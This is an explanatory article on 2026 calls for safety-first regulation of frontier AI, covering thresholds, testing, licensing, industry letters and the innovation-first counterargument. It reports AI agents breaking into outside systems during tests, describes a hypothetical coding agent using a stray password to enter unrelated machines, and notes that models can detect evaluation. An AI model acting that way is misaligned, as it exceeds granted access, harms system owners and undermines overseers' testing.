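# Calls for Safety-First Regulation of Frontier AI by National Governments, the UN and the OECD

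## What frontier AI is and what a safety-first approach would regulate

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of developers build. These models can write software, answer chemistry questions or plan a project, and customers adapt them to uses that their developers never examined. Since 2023 governments have debated whether such models need their own rules. The debate intensified in 2026, after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke into outside systems during tests. On 21 September a group of national leaders endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement that Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched. Supporters of a safety-first approach would make developers prove that a model's risks are under control before going further, while opponents would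 let development proceed and deal with harm when it appears.

### Which models count, and who builds them

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is one that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The definition says "could" because many precautions have to be in place before anyone knows what a model can do. It excludes narrow systems, such as a model that only designs toxic molecules, because the paper considers more targeted law better suited to them. The paper also concedes that its definition is too imprecise for a statute. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023) adds that there is no agreed way to measure whether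 a model is "frontier", so people often use the amount of computing used to train it instead.

By that measure the field is small. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above the European Union's threshold (explained below under regulatory tools). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI built most of them. Others came from Nvidia, the French firm Mistral, Chinese companies such as ByteDance, and Saudi Aramco. The frontier also moves quickly. Epoch estimates that training xAI's Grok-3, from early 2025, took about 22 times as much compute as training OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) reckons that regulators could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies.

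An ordinary AI product does one job, and an existing authority usually understands that job already. CeSIA's *National Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, points out that a traffic safety agency can judge a self-driving car. No existing agency covers everything a frontier model might do. Anderljung and colleagues give three further reasons to regulate frontier models separately: dangerous capabilities can emerge in training without anyone planning or noticing them, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models spread, so people can obtain copies and remove the safeguards. Hausenloy and Dennis give a harmless example of an unexpected capability. Months after the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, outside researchers adapted it to produce music by treating sounds as pictures.

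### Where in a model's life a rule can apply

A rule on training applies before the model exists. Belfield sketches a sequence in which a developer would first notify the government of a planned training run, later submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually need approval. Auditors would meanwhile check large data centres for undeclared training runs.

After training, and often before any customer sees the model, the company's own staff start to use it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this stage carries its own risks. Staff may work with a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, and may let it change experimental code or launch training runs, which no outside customer could do. Regulators see almost none of this. Kwon and Casper compared the main American and European rules as of January 2026 and found the coverage patchy.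 A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, could not be enforced until a model left the company. Laws in California and New York addressed internal use but left key terms such as "extensively" undefined. Readings of the EU's AI Act differ. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, treats models in research and development as outside the Act until they reach the market, but Kwon and Casper think that the research exemption is narrow and that a company's operational use of its own system probably falls under the Act. A rule that applies only from release cannot cover a model that does damage while its developer is still testing it.

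Most frontier AI rules apply when a model is released to outsiders, which is easy to observe. Rules can also apply later, to what customers do with the model, for instance in lending or medical diagnosis. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a long-running dispute over whether to regulate models or uses. Supporters of regulating uses want developers to be free to experiment without licences and technical standards. Supporters of regulating models reply that a few developers can carry the burden of compliance, which leaves everyone else freer to adopt the technology.

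### Who must prove what, and when

Under a safety-first approach, a developer must show that a frontier model's risks are controlled before training, using or releasing it further. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea from industries such as nuclear power, where a reactor's designers have to show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years. In its scheme, the regulator names the categories of risk and sets a limit for each. One category is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The paper suggests a limit of 1 in 100,000 for a widespread case, purely as an illustration. The developer's proof would usually take the form of a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe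 enough in a given setting. The strictest version, in *Taking control* (2023), would ban development above a set amount of computing power unless the developer has such evidence.

An innovation-first approach lets development proceed by default and relies on existing law, voluntary measures or rules made after harm is shown. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay on the technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front, the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that the law should treat innovation as innocent until proven guilty. He would require anyone who wants a restriction to demonstrate the danger and account for the benefits that would be lost. Lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection would deal with harms that occur. But he accepts strict controls in advance where harm is, for example, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic, and he puts autonomous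 weapons in that group.

A hypothetical example shows how much these positions differ in practice. Before releasing a coding agent called Heron, its developer gives it 1,000 jobs on a sealed test network. In three of them, Heron uses a password from a stray file to enter a machine unrelated to the job. In two of those cases, the instructions were so loose that a human engineer might have done the same, but in the third they were not. This result is compatible with a true rate of such incidents anywhere from about 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 115, and nobody knows how closely the test jobs resemble customers' work.

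Suppose a safety-first regulator allows at most one such intrusion per 10,000 jobs. The developer cannot show that Heron meets this limit, so it cannot sell Heron, and if the rule covers internal use, its own engineers must stop using it too. The developer could retrain Heron, but would then need roughly 30,000 jobs in a row without an intrusion to support its claim at 95 per cent confidence. It could also make the case for a narrower release, such as one without network access. If the problem was only a badly written test, the delay will not have benefited customers.

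An innovation-first government would have no grounds to intervene over the same result. The developer would decide whether to repair Heron, delay it, or release it that week with a warning in the manual. Ordinary law on computer misuse, contracts and negligence would apply. If the unexplained intrusion was a real warning and Heron later enters a hospital's records, the hospital would be the first to find out. It would then have to establish what happened, what it lost and who is responsible, and legislators might afterwards write a rule against that kind of failure.

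The two approaches would differ less if test results were clearer. Either would allow Heron's release after 30,000 clean jobs, and Thierer's exception might well cover a Heron that broke out in 900 of 1,000 jobs. They disagree about who should bear the burden of proof when results fall between these extremes, and much about frontier models remains uncertain. Hausenloy and Dennis stress that capability tests cannot prove a model safe, and Wasil and colleagues cite evidence that models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

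Many existing laws fall between the two. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before it releases a new frontier model, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The developer does not need anyone's approval to release the model.

### The regulatory tools

A threshold of computing power determines which models a rule covers. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, which a data centre performing 10^18 operations a second would reach in about 116 days. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities" and places it in a class with extra duties. The Commission can add other models to the class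 and can amend the threshold. Belfield explains that regulators can act on computing power in advance, whereas developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. But a fixed threshold covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, while a threshold that moved with the largest training run to date would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year. More efficient training could also put a dangerous model below the threshold. California set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and, according to PolicyRisk's summary of SB 53, defines a "large" frontier developer as one with revenue above $500 million.

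A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, such as being able to guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon, that triggers extra duties or a government response. Either the regulator or the developer sets the level and uses test results to judge whether a model has reached it. A model that has reached it needs stronger safeguards or must stay at its current stage of development or release. This measures danger more directly than a count of operations, but it depends on good tests and on whoever interprets them, as Heron's three intrusions suggest. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let developers set the levels and required them to disclose when a model exceeded one, according to a California Assembly analysis.

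Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous capabilities and behaviour before its release. Testers try, for instance, to make the trained model find and exploit flaws in software, or watch whether it stays within its instructions. The developer normally runs these tests and, unless a law provides otherwise, decides what the results mean. Anderljung and colleagues want a standard protocol for using the results to decide whether a model is released without restrictions, released with added safeguards, or not released.

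An independent evaluation is an assessment by a qualified party that the developer does not control. An audit is a formal evaluation against a stated standard. The evaluator needs expertise, its own funds and access to the model. Some work may also require access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. The evaluator reports its findings, and a regulator or the developer decides what to do about them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to a later California Assembly analysis.

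Incident reporting requires developers to tell an authority when something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. A report doesn't stop anything by itself, but the authority can use it to investigate, warn other companies or revise its rules. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Kwon and Casper put the deadline under New York's RAISE Act at 72 hours. The developer first judges whether an event qualifies, so what gets reported depends heavily on how the law defines an incident, and a developer might never report three intrusions inside a sealed test network.

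Licensing makes it unlawful to train or release a model without an authority's permission. The developer applies with its safety case and test results, and the authority grants the licence, refuses it or attaches conditions. Anderljung and colleagues discuss licences for release and possibly for development too. Belfield compares approval of training runs to the permission that governments already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Licensing fits the safety-first definition better than the other tools do, and it is what Thierer means by the "permissioned innovation" he objects to.

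A power to halt allows an authority to stop a training run, suspend a model's use or order its withdrawal. The authority, or a court at its request, acts on evidence of a breach or a serious danger, and the activity resumes only once the developer has fixed the fault. Such an order achieves little if the developer cannot switch the model off. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to keep that ability, whereas the draft of a later California bill, SB 53, would have required them only to disclose whether they had it. If a developer has published a model's weights, an order to the developer cannot recall other people's copies.

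### Law, voluntary commitments and recommendations

A demand that developers test their models before release has very different force depending on whether it appears in a statute, a company's policy or an international declaration. A binding rule is a legal duty backed by penalties or by the power to stop an activity. Under SB 53, for example, California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no authority can enforce and that the company or state that made it can withdraw. SB 53 combines the two by letting each large developer write its own safety framework and then requiring the developer to comply with it.

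International recommendations are agreements between governments on what they and others ought to do. They carry political weight, but companies have no duty under them until a national legislature writes the content into law. Treaties, by contrast, bind the states that ratify them. The September 2026 call is a recommendation, so the "mandatory pre-deployment testing" it asks of companies will be mandatory only where governments legislate for it. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the 22 leaders who endorsed the call created no binding regulation or testing regime.

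The United Nations (UN) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) produce most of the international texts at issue. The UN, founded in 1945, works on peace, security and cooperation between states. Its 193 members include nearly every country, among them the United States and China. Governments use the OECD to compare policies, collect statistics and agree on common standards. It has about forty members, mostly wealthy democracies, including the United States, Japan and most EU states but not China or India.

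## The case for putting safety first, and the researchers who made it

Advocates of putting safety first argue that developers are making frontier models more capable faster than anyone is learning to test and control them. They warn that some of the possible failures would be irreversible, or would hurt people in countries that had no say over the model. In their view, competing developers cannot slow down alone, even if they want to, so governments need to set a common minimum standard before harm occurs. In 2026, researchers and executives at the leading companies made this argument themselves, though they did not all rely on the same part of it or ask for the same remedy.

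### How the argument works

The claim that AI capabilities are outrunning control matters most to the researchers who work on controlling AI. Ethan Perez, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend), wrote in July that safety teams "have to sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months", as Business Standard reported. His colleague Samuel Marks thinks researchers still have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), includes a comment from a Google DeepMind researcher that testers can find out whether a model behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing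 so when it matters.

This claim is about relative speed, so it would be wrong if control improved as quickly as capability. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic hope it will. Nolan reports that they think more powerful models mostly follow users' intentions better, and that they hope such models will work out how to build safer successors. But when a more powerful model does depart from those intentions, the consequences can be more severe.

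Governments usually regulate after an accident, such as a crash or a poisoning, has shown them what went wrong, and the new rule protects everyone else. They cannot do this if the first accident destroys civilisation. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, bases most of his case on this point. In comments that Mowshowitz reprints, he says some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2–20 per cent and others at 90 per cent or higher. He argues that officials would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed in this way about its safety.

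A milder version of the case for safety first doesn't require believing that AI could cause extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The world could recover from that, but the hijacked machines would be in every country. This milder argument probably matters most to governments such as Finland's and Norway's, which have little authority over how American companies train their models.

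The argument about competition can be illustrated with two developers, each considering six extra months of safety work. Neither loses ground if both do the work, but if only one does, it loses customers to the other, and the public gains little because the less careful model comes out anyway. Each developer therefore skips the extra work whatever it expects the other to do, although both would prefer that both slowed down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the game theorists' term for this situation to describe the laboratories. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, saw this as the central problem, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The companies could try to reach an agreement, but another OpenAI employee, Geoff Penington, pointed out that a joint slowdown raises antitrust problems, since competition law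 restricts agreements between rivals.

The companies' conduct suggests that they can each slow down alone for at least a few weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while they investigated the summer's break-ins, and Anthropic later delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. But Nolan also reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, but no company has offered to wait that long by itself.

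The case for minimum safety standards set by government depends on both the risk of irreversible failures and competition between developers. If every failure were recoverable, courts could award damages and legislators could learn from mistakes. Developers' own commitments might be enough if competition did not discourage them from holding back. A national law solves only part of the problem, because countries compete too, and a government that restrains its own developers has no guarantee that others will do the same.

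### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in full. The signatories write that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. They see "a real risk" that development will then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and say every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but do not ask anyone to slow down now.

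The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the list of signatories that evening, in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. It had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic accounted for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. The total later reached 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The signatories were a small share of the companies' workforces. An estimate based on LinkedIn headcounts, quoted by Mowshowitz, puts them at about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The letter is therefore better evidence of what prominent researchers think than of what the companies' employees think in general. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive,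 Sam Altman, said that his company had helped to shape the wording, Axios reported.

Many signatories added comments, which differ widely. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* highlights Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not become sprawling. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. By contrast, Gao believes people must coordinate a slowdown to survive, and Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks governments may soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown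 or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

Mowshowitz regards this breadth as the letter's main achievement. Its drafters left the danger vague and separated preparing to slow down from slowing down, so people who doubted the need for a slowdown could still sign. Soares thinks they conceded too much to get signatures. He objects that the phrase "To realize AI's potential" implies AI is a good thing that needs a little extra care, and he doubts that "security measures" would restrain a machine that can improve itself. More than a thousand employees wanted the means of slowing down to exist, but we can't tell from the letter how many of them would use it.

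### The September warnings

Jacob Coxon, whose name was on the July list, resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years researching pretraining (the first and largest phase of training a model) at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed any rival would be less responsible. According to the Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, Coxon called Anthropic's reasoning a "hubristic gamble" that people inside a company should not be settling over its internal chat. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American laboratories more likely, but that preventing a global race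 might require a temporary ban on improving capabilities. The posts reached 100 million people, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

People had resigned in this way before, mostly from OpenAI, but this time current employees agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans as "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees were more concerned.

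Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement that nobody can check against a record of past cases, but other researchers have given similar estimates. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10 per cent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent covers only ten years, and is 10,000 times the illustrative limit that Wasil and colleagues suggested for a widespread loss of control. The comparison is loose, because Hubinger was speaking of the whole industry. It still explains why the argument appeals even to people who distrust his number, since an estimate a hundred times lower would also be far above the limit.

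Two former AI lab researchers spoke to NBC in the same week, and Courtney Rozen quoted them in a news-agency story. Josh Engels, who had worked on safety at Google DeepMind, said, "There are no adults in the room." Joe Benton, who had led a safety research team at Anthropic, feared that AI would progress too fast "for us to get our act together in time" unless people worried about it now. Both had moved to METR, a nonprofit that measures whether and when AI systems might threaten society. Their concern was mainly about time, and neither remark depends on a particular probability of extinction.

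### Amodei's proposal

Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) the following weekend, giving two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which he thought every developer should treat as its own. He had seen little point in the 2023 calls for a pause because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he now thinks extra time would be useful.

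He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, examine training as well as finished models, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise obstruct them.
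- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluator step was the only one Anthropic could take alone, and it committed to taking it immediately. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and he wanted outsiders to confirm that they had. He did not propose to stop training.

Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right" and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. These endorsements committed the companies to less than the headlines suggested. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk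 later said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a product would do little to address Amodei's first concern, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

On 30 November Amodei turned the proposal into principles for legislation, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises. The law would apply only to frontier companies, which would have to assess a model's risks when they started training it, when they started using it internally and when they released it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block any training, internal use or release that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable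 model to help build its successors, except on safety work. Regulators would also stop models that passed certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety. This rule comes close to the safety-first approach, but Amodei suggests no values for the thresholds, and high ones would leave the rule with little effect.

### Testing, the means to slow down, and slowing down

The people involved were asking for different things, though newspapers often reported all of it as a call to slow AI down. Mandatory testing would delay only the developers whose models fail. Anthropic proposed a testing law in June, well before Amodei asked for a slowdown. According to The Decoder, each covered developer would have to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to the company, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most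 lenient. By September, OpenAI was also asking for mandatory national safety requirements.

The July letter is about the ability to slow AI development across the whole industry, which nobody has yet. Building that ability would require agreeing in advance on what a slowdown would restrict and how each side would check the other's compliance. A later policy report by the Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the US government use its AI talks with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance with them. A government could do all this without ever ordering a slowdown.

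In his September essay, Amodei asks for an actual slowdown, though not a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. Others find his version too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said nothing in the November proposal would prevent a dramatic acceleration, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Members of Congress Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want a temporary pause on advanced development and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

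The categories can overlap. In July Mowshowitz opposed a forced general slowdown, at least based on what he knew before the Hugging Face attack, but he wanted any laboratory that failed its tests to stop training until it passed. If current methods cannot make a model pass, a law requiring this would in effect pause training.

### Whether company leaders gain from the rules they ask for

When Amodei asked the industry to slow down, his company was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial incentives produce a race to the bottom, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A leading company could well benefit, because a slowdown might preserve its lead, smaller rivals might find the rules harder to afford, and a warning that a product is dangerously powerful is also a kind of advertisement.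 Some of the July signatories worried that a future system might favour a few large companies.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, called the November essay "very good" and agreed with many of its proposals, but objected that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have displaced certain state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, fear that even Amodei's scheme would give companies "a stamp of approval" while they proceeded dangerously, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be.

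Amodei's November essay addresses some of this. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes passages in which Amodei says that federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not shield a company from lawsuits. Those terms would also burden Anthropic. The warnings did not come only from people with shares to sell. Coxon gave up his job, and Engels and Benton had left for METR, a nonprofit, although Amodei names METR as an example of an evaluator and it would have more work under his plan.

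The criticism of executives' motives does not refute the premises of the safety-first argument, because those motives do not change how well anyone can control a frontier model. It does weaken the case for letting companies write the law or decide how much their evaluators see. Mowshowitz reports that the laboratories have so far given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. As a fair test of Anthropic's sincerity, Bullock suggests that someone draft the strong bill Amodei describes and that the company say publicly whether it supports the bill.

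### Whether the focus on catastrophe crowds out other harms

Other critics think the safety agenda is too narrow. A model could pass every test for biological weapons and loss of control and still put people out of work, widen inequality, discriminate against job applicants or harm children who talk to it. Taking these harms seriously doesn't require a forecast about superintelligence. Legislators have limited time, and if they spend a year on extinction risk, they may have little left for these other harms. The July letter doesn't mention any of them by name.

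AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* takes the criticism further, arguing that AI will probably resemble electricity or the internet, with effects that spread over decades and remain under human control. In that case, the real dangers would be those of earlier technologies, such as inequality, and drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse. The essay recommends reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient. On this view, the first premise of the safety-first argument is false, and more attention to jobs or children would not fix that.

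Supporters of frontier rules can answer that the two sets of harms need different laws. A labour ministry or an equality regulator can already act on how an employer uses AI, but no single agency's field covers frontier models. Some supporters have also addressed the wider agenda. Amodei counts serious economic disruption among AI's main risks, and in a June 2026 essay he covered tax and economic policy alongside public safety. Anthropic also published a framework on job displacement.

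The worry about crowding out is still reasonable, because legislators bargain. US legislators have been arguing over how much state AI law a federal statute should override. Mowshowitz, who wants states to keep their powers over frontier models, sees "room for preemption" on content labelling, deepfakes and child safety, which he treats as ordinary regulatory questions. A bill on those terms could strengthen protection against catastrophe while weakening state protection for children.

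## The case for putting innovation first

People who want innovation to come first usually accept that AI carries risks. Their strongest argument is that restraint also does harm, and that its victims are harder to identify than those of a dangerous model that a regulator allows. If a useful model is delayed by six months, for example, nobody can name the patients who would have lived had it arrived sooner. The US administration is the most powerful supporter of this view, since most frontier developers are American. Some executives, trade groups and supporters of open models share parts of it but disagree with one another about liability and chip sales to China.

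### The US administration's policy

President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's AI policies in January 2025, within days of returning to office, and told agencies to remove barriers to American leadership, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security*. His administration gave its reasons that July in an AI Action Plan, available as an unofficial copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The administration called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It asked agencies to find and repeal rules that needlessly hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funding. But it also conceded that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", and proposed government research on control and interpretability (explaining why a model produces a given output). The plan mostly assigns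 work to federal agencies and leaves developers free of new duties.

The administration took a harder line on the states that December. In the plan, it had promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. The White House's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens instead with American "dominance across many domains". The order set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". So the administration is open to a federal AI law, provided that it is light and displaces heavier state ones.

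Trump nearly signed an order on frontier models on 21 May 2026 but cancelled the ceremony. In *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Lennett (2026) attributes the change to an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and former White House AI lead David Sacks. Trump himself said that the United States led everybody and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Magnolia Tribune, *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*, 2026).

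On 2 June he signed a very similar text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under this order, security agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The scheme is voluntary, and nothing in the order may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify on that ground.

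Trump's public remarks in September were blunter than his orders. When reporters asked on 10 September about warnings of human extinction, he said he was concerned about what would happen "if we don't win AI", Mint reported. Four days later, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for a slowdown, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. In the same post he claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He has used some of that power. Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) mentions a temporary ban on one of Anthropic's more advanced models. A developer facing such discretion can't know beforehand what will get a model banned, and might well prefer a written rule.

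In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Arab News reported him saying that his government would encourage the technology rather than rein it in, and would monitor it through the Department of Justice. He also compared warnings about AI to warnings about global warming, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'*. The comparison does little to support his case, because scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the climate, and a wrong forecast about one danger would be almost no evidence about another.

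Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a better argument to the Security Council the next day. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted international bodies to share best practice so that each country could build its own expertise, and he opposed a global regulator. Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported that he told other governments they should legislate for their own people, as Americans' representatives would for Americans. He saw no reason to pause, given the steps the United States had already taken.

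Kratsios's argument is about who should make the rules and leaves national parliaments free to make strict ones, so a supporter of safety-first regulation could accept it and still want a tough American law. The argument works less well for countries with no frontier developers. On the day Kratsios spoke, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government website in June. Australian expertise would help the government notice such an intrusion but would give it no say over how OpenAI tests its agents in California.

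### Lives and growth lost to delay

Suppose a new model would help chemists find a drug that prevents 1,000 deaths a month. If waiting for a licence delays the drug by six months, 6,000 people die who would have lived, and no inquiry will examine their deaths. A licensing office will tend to be too cautious, because an official can lose her job for approving a harmful model but probably won't for holding back a helpful one too long. Critics have long said this of drug regulators, and Lennett reports that some administration officials had likened the intended oversight of AI to the US drug regulator before the order ruled out anything of the kind.

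Supporters of putting innovation first also point to economic growth. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a summit in June that governments should see AI through "the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Trump expects AI to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. If he is even roughly right, delaying AI by a few months would mean losing a lot of growth. One trade group estimates that overriding state AI laws would produce $600 billion in federal savings, though Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

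Supporters of safety first reply that testing delays only the few most capable models, and only those that fail are delayed for long. The Action Plan offers some support for this. In it, the administration argues that the bottleneck is "not necessarily the availability of models" but slow adoption, especially in large organisations, and blames slow uptake in health care partly on distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. A hospital that hasn't yet adopted last year's model loses little when next year's comes late, and a trusted safety standard might persuade it to start using AI.

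How much benefit is lost to delay therefore depends on how much of it requires the next frontier model rather than wider use of existing models. The share that requires a new model is probably high in mathematics or drug discovery, where a more capable model may solve problems that its predecessor could not, and probably low in office paperwork.

### Laws that already apply

Existing laws already apply when an AI agent breaks into a bank's computers. Trump's June order tells the attorney general to give priority to the statutes on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud when people use AI to break into computers. Consumer protection, negligence and product liability laws also apply, as do the rules of whatever industry uses the model. These laws cover harms that no legislator foresaw, which a list of required tests cannot do.

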